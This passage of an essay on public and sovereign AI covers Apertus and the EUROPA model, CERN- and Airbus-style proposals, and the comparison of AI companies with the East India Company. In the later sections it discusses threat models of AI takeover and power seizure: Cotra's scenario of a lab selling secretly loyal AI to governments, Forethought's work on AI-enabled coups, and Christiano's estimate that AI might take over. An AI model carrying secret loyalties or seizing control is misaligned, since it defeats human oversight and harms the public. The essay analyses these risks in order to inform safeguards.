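The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus. Its chatbot had weaker document search, and Liip gave it half as much text per question because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's. Some failures came from the search. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.5 replied that its documents didn't contain the name, which is better than the outdated name Apertus 1.0 gave. When Liip put the same 20 questions to both current systems, Luna won six, Apertus won two and 12 were ties.

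The claim is partly right for everyday questions. Apertus is often as good as a cheap commercial model, though it is less reliable and costs more. It does better in translation. Artificialy often prefers it for Switzerland's national languages and for confidential documents, and the migration office in Ticino needs both.

Other tasks need a better model. The clearest examples are the contests Noah Smith described, such as cybersecurity and lawsuits, where how good a model must be depends on the opponent. Schneier and Sanders suggest using public AI to speed up court processes. Apertus may be good enough for a court's own paperwork, but a litigant who had to rely on it against an opponent using a frontier model would be at a disadvantage.

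Long tasks are also difficult because errors accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish 36% of 20-step jobs, while a model that is right 99% of the time will finish 82%. A small difference on single questions therefore becomes a large one when the model works as an agent. Apertus is weak in these areas. The team's own benchmarks show the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, and Artificialy finds it behind them as an agent too.

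"Adequate" is a doubtful standard in medicine too, even though there is no opponent. Schneier and Sanders imagine public AI flagging early signs of cancer. If a better model would find more tumours, patients have good reason to want it, and a hospital would have to justify using a worse one.

The "vast majority" of applications may well be undemanding if we count requests, but those applications could still provide a minority of AI's value, for the same reason that open-weight models can process most tokens and bring in little of the revenue.

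The essay also compares Apertus with the wrong rival, when the relevant alternative is a free open-weight model. A government that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the frontier, and run it in its own data centre. Italy and Czechia have restricted remote use of DeepSeek's models but allow locally hosted copies. Public spending on training is justified only if it produces something that these free models lack.

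AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model, and Chinese developers rarely publish theirs. A country that trains its own models also keeps people who know how to do it, which would matter if companies stopped publishing weights. But Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that being truly open-source lowers a model's performance, because the developer can't use some data.

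Schneier and Sanders also argue that Switzerland's low spending proves that practical AI doesn't require the companies' enormous training runs. But the Swiss could spend so little partly because they built on work that others had paid for, and such savings last only as long as someone keeps funding new work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues based their training software on Nvidia's code and followed Meta's Llama 3 in part of the design.

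### EUROPA

The EU's project is more ambitious. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, invited proposals for an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) calls for a frontier model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

The rules in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) required a private company to lead. Applicants had to be established and controlled in the EU and to have already built models with more than 100 billion parameters. EUROPA is therefore a private project that uses public computing power, whereas Apertus came from universities.

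On June 19, the European Commission named the winner, a consortium led by Domyn, in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn, founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius, sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. Its partners in the consortium are two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's network of applied research laboratories. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. The new model will cover all 24 official EU languages and, according to 葉 (2026) in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, will have about 500 billion parameters.

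The consortium can use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. It had begun training by late October and planned to present the model in June 2027, before its year of access ended, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026).

Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, defends the project by comparing AI models to electricity, without which even the best factories are useless. He argues that if Europe only writes applications for foreign models, someone else controls its access to them. Events that summer supported his warning. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that foreign nationals temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

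However, EUROPA would not make Europe independent. Domyn works closely with the American chip company Nvidia. Its backers include Abu Dhabi's G42 and the American bank BNY, according to Marchandon's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. Europe would still gain a model that no foreign government could switch off once people had copied it.

### What the grant can buy

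The value of the grant depends on the size of EuroHPC. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. The older machines bring the total to perhaps 40,000 H100 equivalents, and new installations may have raised it further. If the total is between 40,000 and 100,000, the grant's 2.5% share is between 1,000 and 2,500 chips, which would cost roughly $16–40 million to rent for a year.

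At 40% of rated speed, those chips could perform between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations in a year. That is two to five times the compute behind Apertus, and enough for a good model. DeepSeek V3 is a "mixture of experts" model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The grant could cover at least four such runs, and EUROPA will use the same kind of design.

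DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, though. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will take about 10²⁸ FLOP by the time EUROPA appears, several hundred times what the grant provides. Better methods will make up some of the difference, but other developers can use most of them too.

Domyn may contribute more computing power than the public grant. Clubic reports that the consortium can also draw on a cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, which would equal about 13,500 H100s. Using the whole cluster for a year would supply five to 13 times as much computing power as the grant. But Domyn (2026) said in June that it was still building its supercomputer, and it also has customers to serve.

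Sharka told Marchandon that Europe already has what it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. The comparison is correct but leaves out the computing power used for experiments before the final training run.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has estimated that a competitive "CERN for AI", named after Europe's particle physics laboratory, would cost €30–35 billion over three years. EUROPA's grant and Domyn's entire cluster together come to about $250 million a year at the same rental price, roughly a fiftieth of the average yearly cost of that project. Even the project's three-year total is less than the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

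EUROPA is therefore likely to produce a model that trails the leading ones but is still useful, especially in languages that American and Chinese developers neglect. There is little evidence for the Commission's statement that the model will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". In its announcement, Domyn describes the expertise that Europe will gain as more important than the model, which is a more defensible aim.

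### What made CERN work

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect the following year. Because a treaty is hard to leave on a whim, the laboratory can plan machines that take decades. Each member pays according to its national income but has one vote on the governing council, so Germany pays far more than Portugal without being able to outvote it. Governments could still leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

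The nature of particle physics also helped CERN. A large accelerator has to be in one place, and no European country wanted to pay for the biggest one alone. Physicists who wanted to use it had to go to Geneva, and no company was offering them a better machine or ten times the salary.

CERN produces knowledge that nobody can sell. Its convention rules out work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results. Members don't argue over who will own discoveries such as the Higgs boson. CERN did invent something of great commercial value, the World Wide Web, but it gave the software away in 1993.

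CERN's model of a treaty and a shared budget could carry over to AI, but the budget would have to be larger and the agreement would have to come faster. The Centre for Future Generations' estimate is about eight times CERN's annual budget. CERN took about five years to go from the first proposals to a treaty in force. At the current rate, the compute for a frontier training run would grow about 3,000-fold in that time.

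A single site is useful for AI but less necessary than for CERN's accelerators, because developers already split training runs between data centres. Every government would like one of those data centres on its own territory, so a joint laboratory would have to resist pressure to scatter its machines, which CERN largely avoided.

CERN's non-commercial product is the part of its model that transfers worst to AI, because a frontier model is worth money to companies and is useful to armies and spies. If a CERN for AI published its weights, its members' rivals would get them for free, along with any dangerous abilities. If it kept them secret, members would have to agree on who could use the model and for what. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* lists securing "geopolitically-sensitive research" among the conditions for success, which is hard to combine with CERN's practice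 of publishing everything.

Money is also a problem. The same proposal estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. If a laboratory spread €32.5 billion over three years to keep pace with that growth, it would spend about €2 billion in the first year, €7 billion in the second and €24 billion in the third. It would then need €83 billion in the fourth. No group of governments is likely to pay that for long. The think tank concludes that the EU must begin earning money from AI and reinvesting it, but a laboratory that sold its results to fund further development would no longer be much like CERN.

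The CERN model suits research on AI safety much better. Tests for dangerous abilities and methods for finding out what a network has learned are useful to everyone and hard to profit from, and publishing them usually does little harm. Developing them also costs far less than competing to build the most capable models, but safety researchers need access to strong models, which companies may refuse.

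### Companies, coalitions and a commons

People who accept that AI is a commercial product often prefer another European example, Airbus. France and Germany founded it in 1970 because no single European manufacturer could compete with Boeing, and Spain and Britain joined later. Governments lent money to develop each aircraft, and the company repaid them out of sales. Similarly, middle-sized powers would jointly finance an "Airbus for AI", and customers would gradually take over the cost. Managers, rather than the founding states, would make most of the decisions.

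This solves part of the money problem, since a successful product pays for its successor, but it works slowly. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, after 33 years. Airlines also buy the same type of aircraft for decades, so a late entrant has time to recover its costs, whereas an AI model can be out of date within months. The loans also led to a trade dispute. The United States complained about them to the World Trade Organization in 2004, and the two sides reached a truce only in 2021.

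An Airbus for AI would have to aim to build models at or near the frontier, because its customers could otherwise use open-weight models for free. That makes it the riskiest of these plans for the governments paying for it. If it succeeded, there would be one more powerful AI company. The founding states would have a say in how it behaved, but most people affected by it would have no more control over it than they have over Google.

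*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) starts from the same worry about depending on the United States and China, and proposes that other countries combine their resources to develop advanced AI. Before starting, the partners would have to agree on how votes relate to financial contributions. The largest contributors might prefer to build alone if every member had an equal vote, but if votes were allocated by contribution, the smaller members would depend on France or Germany instead of the United States.

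A looser coalition could avoid some of these quarrels. Each member would keep its data and machines at home, train its own copy of a model and exchange only the updates, so no government would have to send its citizens' records abroad. This would resemble decentralised training, but with a few well-connected data centres. Members would still need a common design and somebody to combine the updates, and they would have no more computing power in total than they do now.

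In *Next Frontier AI*, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, announces a programme of five to seven years to create at least three European labs. They would look for new kinds of models instead of competing with today's language models. This could be a bargain if the next advance comes from a new idea, but if it comes from more computing power, the labs will have to pay as much for it as everyone else. Having three labs also means that one bad decision can't ruin the whole programme.

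Konwinski's research commons has the most modest aim, since it would only supplement the largest labs, so it avoids the enormous cost of a CERN or an Airbus. Its weakness is that it mixes public, philanthropic and corporate funding. If companies supplied most of the chips, they could influence what researchers studied, and some of them would be the same companies whose power the commons was supposed to balance. Such influence would be less likely if public funding were large enough to keep the commons running after a company withdrew.

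### A public option for the United States

The United States already has frontier labs, so the argument for a public option there is less about foreign dependence. A public option is a service, such as a public library or state university, that the government offers alongside private ones. It is open to anyone and voluntary, which makes it a milder step than state ownership of existing AI companies.

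Advocates of public models include the journalist Ezra Klein and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University. In a 2023 *New York Times* column, *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, Klein worried about how companies that depend on advertising would use chatbots, which can be very persuasive. That is a reason to want a public model, which would have no advertisers to please.

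The Vanderbilt group's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, is about the government's own needs. A government that buys all its AI from a few contractors must accept their prices and conflicts of interest. It may also lack staff who can judge what the contractors tell it. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to have its own computing power, models and engineers.

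An older argument comes from the 1930s, when Franklin Roosevelt defended the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, partly as a "yardstick". By producing power itself, the government would learn what power cost and could tell when private utilities charged too much. A public AI developer could likewise learn what training and safety testing cost, which frontier labs rarely disclose.

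Schneier and Sanders also argue that companies now decide in private how an AI system treats copyrighted work and who gets served first when computing power runs short. A public agency making these decisions could be required to hold hearings, publish its reasons and answer to elected representatives.

Schneier and Sanders's main example is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Before the attack, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence but overruled employees who wanted to alert the police. Schneier and Sanders want democratic institutions to make such decisions. But Nick Felker, a reader of their essay, asked whether a national chatbot would be secretly watching every resident. The state would hold the conversations and also command the police, so a public service would need stricter privacy rules than a private one.

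A public option would also not give the government any say over how private labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic train their next models. It would limit what those companies can charge or impose, because people could use the public model instead.

### Cost, delay and political control

The most obvious objection is the cost. A public lab at the frontier would need tens of billions of dollars a year, and American plans have been far smaller. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. At its expected 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in 19 days.

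Advocates can reply that a public option doesn't have to lead. Apertus probably cost about as much to train as a few miles of motorway. But a model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to run, and Liip paid four times as much per token for Apertus as for Luna. The better reply is that the government could leave most of the training to others. It could host the strongest open-weight models on public machines, check them for safety and privacy, and save its training budget for neglected languages and research. The Public AI Inference Utility already offers a hosted service of this kind for Apertus 1.5, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). This approach would widen access at a fraction of the price, but only as long as companies kept publishing good models.

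Governments also buy things slowly. The Commission moved quickly on EUROPA, choosing a winner only four months after the call for proposals, but the planned release is still 16 months after the call. At recent growth rates, the compute for a frontier training run will increase about ninefold in that time. The Swiss avoided much of the delay by using a supercomputer they already had. A permanent public computing service with its own budget could do the same, whereas holding a new competition for every model would add months each time.

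The risk of political interference is a harder objection to answer. A commenter on Schneier's blog, K.S., predicted that a nationalised AI would be full of patronage jobs and more likely than a private one to entrench those in power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A president who could dismiss the managers of a public lab could enforce such standards more directly.

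Private ownership offers limited protection, since that order was aimed at private suppliers. Full openness offers more, because if a government changed a model like Apertus to flatter itself, outsiders could compare versions, inspect the training data and keep using the old version. But most people would use the official website instead of downloading the model, so a public option would also need managers whom ministers can't easily dismiss. Universities in democracies often have that independence, which is a good reason to let them build the model.

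The last difficulty is that the government would compete with companies it regulates. Officials might write rules that suit their own model, or overlook its faults. The EU is already in this position, because the Commission enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and has also chosen and equipped one of those developers.

From the 1940s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A public AI lab could be separate from its regulator from the start, and the regulator could have the same powers over it as over private labs. The regulator might also benefit, because it could hire engineers who had learned to train large models at the public lab rather than at the private companies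 they would inspect.

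## The East India Company comparison: can a company outgrow the state?

A regulator can do little if the company it regulates is stronger than the government behind it. Gautam Mukunda, who writes about corporate management for Bloomberg, worries that AI companies could become that strong. His July 2026 column, which ran in Malaysia's The Star as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, opens with a G7 summit in France where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat with the leaders of seven of the world's most powerful countries. Mukunda thinks the leaders treated the executives like peers.

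Mukunda's precedent is the British East India Company, which received its charter in 1600 and went from trading to ruling. It minted coins, ran courts, levied taxes and kept an army of about 260,000 men, who swore loyalty to the company, not the Crown. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it raised them during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its stock or were paid by it. Britain took over its lands and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

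### Checking the history

Mukunda's dates are right, but the numbers are less certain. William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the company, told the same story in an August 2026 *New York Times* essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *how the worlds most powerful company was dismantled*. He puts the company's army at about 200,000 in 1803. Both writers say it was roughly twice the size of Britain's army, which can't be true of both figures in the same year. Mukunda doesn't date the larger figure, so the two may describe different periods. The writers also differ on how many members of Parliament owned shares, which Dalrymple estimates at about 40%.

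Both accounts make the company sound more independent of Britain than it was. Dalrymple writes that it answered to nobody but its shareholders, yet its monopoly came from the Crown, and Parliament repeatedly changed the terms. In 1772, after the famine in Bengal and a collapse in its share price, the company asked for a bailout. The government advanced it £1.4 million the next year, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act, an early attempt at state control. An act of 1784 put a government board over the company's political decisions in India. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813, and 20 years later made it stop trading altogether.

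The takeover of 1858 therefore completed an 85-year process. Britain could probably have won a direct confrontation with the company at any point, but for much of that time it lacked the will, partly because so many legislators owned shares and partly because the company's collapse would have damaged public credit.

The states the company did overpower were Indian. It conquered much of the subcontinent between 1756 and 1803, while the Mughal Empire was breaking up, with help from British warships and regiments. That makes the precedent more worrying for countries that rely on foreign AI than for the United States. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes today's technology giants as increasingly "instruments of state power", as the company once was for the Crown. A small country in a dispute with an American AI company might also end up in a dispute with the US government.

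### Force, land, taxes and distance

The army was the biggest difference between the East India Company and an ordinary business. No AI company has soldiers, though several supply armed forces. The Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and OpenAI works with the defence firm Anduril on countering drones.

A supplier can have some military power without any troops. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to enable his Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple compares this to the East India Company's directors in London deciding which Indian rulers to fight and which to bribe. The comparison goes too far, because Musk could withhold a service but couldn't order an attack. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, now also owns a frontier AI lab, and an army that relied on a lab's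 models could be refused service in the same way.

AI companies govern no territory comparable to the East India Company's Bengal. Their data centres stand on land where others make the laws and neighbours can object. Dalrymple reports that organised local opposition blocked or delayed 75 large projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

The East India Company had the right to tax Bengal, so people there couldn't refuse to pay it. An AI company has to persuade customers to pay, but it might still make a government depend on its money. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which AI does most of the work and AI companies provide most of the tax revenue, so officials have less reason to look after voters whose labour no longer matters. Britain had a milder version of this problem. By Dalrymple's figures, the East India Company's annual spending in Britain at the end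 of the 18th century equalled about a quarter of the government's.

Distance protected the East India Company from its own government. A letter from London to Calcutta could take six months by sea, so ministers often heard about a war long after it had begun. Secrecy can protect an AI lab in the same way. If a lab uses a model internally for months before announcing it, officials are making decisions about old technology, and the faster AI improves, the further behind they fall. This is the easiest of the company's advantages for a lab to acquire, since the lab only has to withhold information.

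AI companies are also spending heavily on politics. Dalrymple reports that the biggest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and had roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Mukunda describes a Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million, some of them on opposite sides. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda argues that such spending frightens other politicians even when it fails. That's plausible but hard to check, and the primary's result suggests that money doesn't reliably win elections.

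### The case that the danger is overstated

Comparisons between companies and countries often exaggerate the companies' size. Dalrymple points out that investors value the chip maker Nvidia at over $5 trillion, roughly the gross domestic product (GDP) of Germany. But a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while GDP measures what a country produces in one year. Nvidia doesn't have $5 trillion to spend, and it can't tax or conscript anyone.

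Annual income is a fairer measure, and 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives its revenue for the first nine months of the year as $33.2 billion, an annual rate of about $44 billion. That is less than 0.04% of world GDP, if world GDP is around $120 trillion, and less than 1% of US federal spending.

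These figures are less reassuring as a forecast. Anthropic's revenue for the same nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, so it grew 13-fold in a year. At that pace it would pass 1% of world GDP in about 15 months. Companies almost never keep growing that fast, but we can't infer from the size of today's companies how large the biggest AI company might become.

States also have force, courts and licences, which revenue cannot replace. In October 2020 Jack Ma, co-founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. Within days the authorities cancelled the stock market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. They later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion and forced Ant to restructure. Democracies have to follow slower procedures, but they can also fine a company, refuse it permits or stop buying from it. The US government stopped buying from Anthropic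 during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that better AI would quickly give anyone such power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Five months later, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. They expect AI to change the world, but slowly.

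Arvind Narayanan separates what a model can do from what people manage to do with it. After a lab trains a better model, someone has to turn it into a reliable product. Businesses then have to buy it, retrain their staff and reorganise their work. Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and it took around four decades for most of them to redesign their factories around many small motors. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he expects AI's effects to take "decades, not months or years".

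An AI company would face the same delays in gaining political power. It can't run the police until the police have bought its products, tested them and come to rely on them, which gives everyone else time to notice and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor sum up this view in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, where they say that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

Surveys give them some support. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37% of 1,719 respondents reported that AI contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. But these are averages across many industries, and Anthropic's growth suggests that some customers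 adopt AI very quickly. An AI lab can also use its models in its own research without waiting for others to adopt them.

### Cotra's reply

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, builds her argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) on that kind of internal use. She begins by noting that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She expects that people will likewise need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do or to defend against intelligent drones. If so, police forces and armies may adopt AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, because waiting would leave them defenceless.

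At present several companies could supply that protection, since the leaders are within a few months of one another. Cotra argues that an intelligence explosion could change this, for the same reason that open-weight models could fall further behind in ability without falling further behind in months. Suppose one lab is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster, and the leader gets this boost first. By the time its closest rival reaches the same point, the leader has made what would ordinarily be 30 months' worth of further progress. While progress stays at a steady speed,

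gap in capability = lead in time × speed of progress,

where a speed of 1 is the ordinary pace. The tenfold speed-up is an invented figure, and Cotra doesn't commit herself to one.

The police and the army would then have to choose between the leading company's AI and something far weaker. Cotra writes that we might have to rely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude. She describes two ways the company could exploit this. It could train AI to obey the company or its chief executive and sell that AI to the government, which would be like letting foreign double agents run the state. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use their labour to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

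The East India Company needed people to fight for it, and in 1857 many of its Indian soldiers mutinied. 80,000 Hours points out that large undertakings have always needed many people, who have to believe the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A company that used AI for most of its work would need to persuade far fewer people, and far fewer could refuse to take part.

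Cotra's scenario assumes that AI greatly speeds up AI research, and that the leading lab can stop rivals and spies from stealing its models, control its own AI, and turn its advantage into power before the government steps in. Timing matters because the advantage may not last. In the example, the gap shrinks back to three months' worth of ordinary progress once both labs have had their burst and research returns to its usual pace.

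Experts disagree about the speed-up. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August 2026, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, expects that to change soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, published in November, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. But mathematics may be easier to automate, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

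Christiano also doubts that companies can control what they build. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, AI systems would have about an even chance of taking over. Cotra takes this danger seriously too. A company can use AI to seize power only if the AI does what the company wants, so if Christiano is right about both speed and control, an intelligence explosion might leave neither companies nor governments in charge.

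Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the weapons scenario, because even a brilliant drone design needs factories, materials and test flights, which a government could notice. It is weaker against hacking, which might disable an army's computers without the attacker building anything. It is also weak against the scenario in which the company sells disloyal AI, since the government would install that AI itself.

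### Selling what the lab uses, and obeying the law

One way to prevent this would be to keep several companies equally capable. Cotra thinks that would be difficult to arrange, and that a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in two rules, both of which would need a third party to check that companies complied:

1. AI companies must let anyone buy any model that they use internally.
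2. They must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them to do something different.

The research organisation Forethought had published a similar diagnosis a year earlier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities that would help someone stage a coup. Cotra's first rule would reduce exclusive access, and her second deals with both kinds of loyalty.

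The first rule would conflict with the way Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which it used itself but sold only to trusted defenders. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to stop using the model or sell a powerful hacking tool to everyone. A weaker rule could allow sales to approved buyers only, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve. Even the strict version wouldn't make access equal, because a lab could run millions of copies of its best model at cost and charge everyone else a price few could afford.

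The second rule leaves a lot undecided because the law does. A company can legally gain power by lobbying or buying its competitors, and a government with a compliant legislature could rewrite the laws that the models had to obey. The models would still refuse to help with an illegal coup, and outsiders would have a standard to test them against. Catching secret loyalties early is important because they could survive a change of owner. Britain gained the East India Company's army in 1858 by transferring it to the Crown, but if a government nationalised an AI company whose models secretly obeyed its founder, the models might continue to do so.

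### Estimating the probability

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people (the East India Company had 24 directors) will end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. Most of the risk involves a head of government, sometimes in partnership with an AI company, so the 8% leaves out some of the ways a company's leader could become one of those people.

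Both figures assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century. They also assume that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would halve the estimates to about 12% and 4%, then add whatever risk remained if either assumption failed.

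The estimates are judgements rather than measurements. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes why such forecasts are hard to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by having them predict something definite by a deadline and then waiting, but nobody can wait until the end of the century to check this estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

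Harford mentions a partial solution from a project involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives. We can observe those, and they may tell us something about the larger risks. Researchers could study corporate power similarly, for example by tracking how long labs use a model before telling the government about it.

The 8% rests on nonplus's view that the main obstacle to a company's leader is the government at home, which could notice the company's growing power and step in. The US government is clearly strong enough to do so, but officials might not see the danger in time, because in Cotra's scenario the most capable models may be ones that nobody outside the lab has used. Telling officials about such models would therefore reduce the risk, whether it is 8% or 1%.

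### Who governs Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how power had become concentrated among people in his position "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Mint's Aman Gupta. The documents for Anthropic's stock market listing later that year set out who holds this power inside the company.

Ordinary investors have very little control over Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders control a single special share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the special share, so four founders are enough to control that 50.1%.

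The founders also own ordinary shares. A second Financial Express article puts each founder's stake at about 3.2% of those shares after the listing, or about 22% together. With these shares included, the seven have about 61% of the votes when they agree.

But they don't choose most of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board and can remove the directors it elects. It has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through those directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would choose their own successors, so the public has no vote there either.

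Some provisions give the founders more influence than the trust's majority suggests. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election at a time, which would make it hard for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly.

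This structure makes it very hard for anyone to buy control of Anthropic or for investors to force it to put profit before safety. It also spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, which Musk controls. But the seven founders left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so their votes may not be independent.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's AI safe. He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors could read the terms and decline to buy shares, but other people affected by Anthropic's decisions had no such choice, and political pressure is one of the few ways they can influence the company.

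The founders' control also depends on the state, because their one share outvotes billions of others only while courts enforce the company's rules. Those rules cover who appoints directors and who wins a shareholder vote, but they don't prevent someone with access to a model's training from secretly making it loyal to one person. Cotra therefore wants controls inside the lab and somebody outside to check them.

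## Proposals for state control, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government is well placed to check an AI company from outside, but it may also be a customer with its own aims. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government tried to shut it out of federal business. The dispute showed how much power each side had over the other, and it is a useful test for proposals to give the state more control over AI.

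### Two uses of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users were looser than those for the public. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

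The Pentagon worked under those terms until autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause into all its AI contracts.

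Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and he argued that Congress had written the existing surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. A rule that worked when analysts had to read messages one at a time may do little to limit surveillance by a machine that can read all of them.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as too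 dangerous to buy and as essential to the department.

### What the government did

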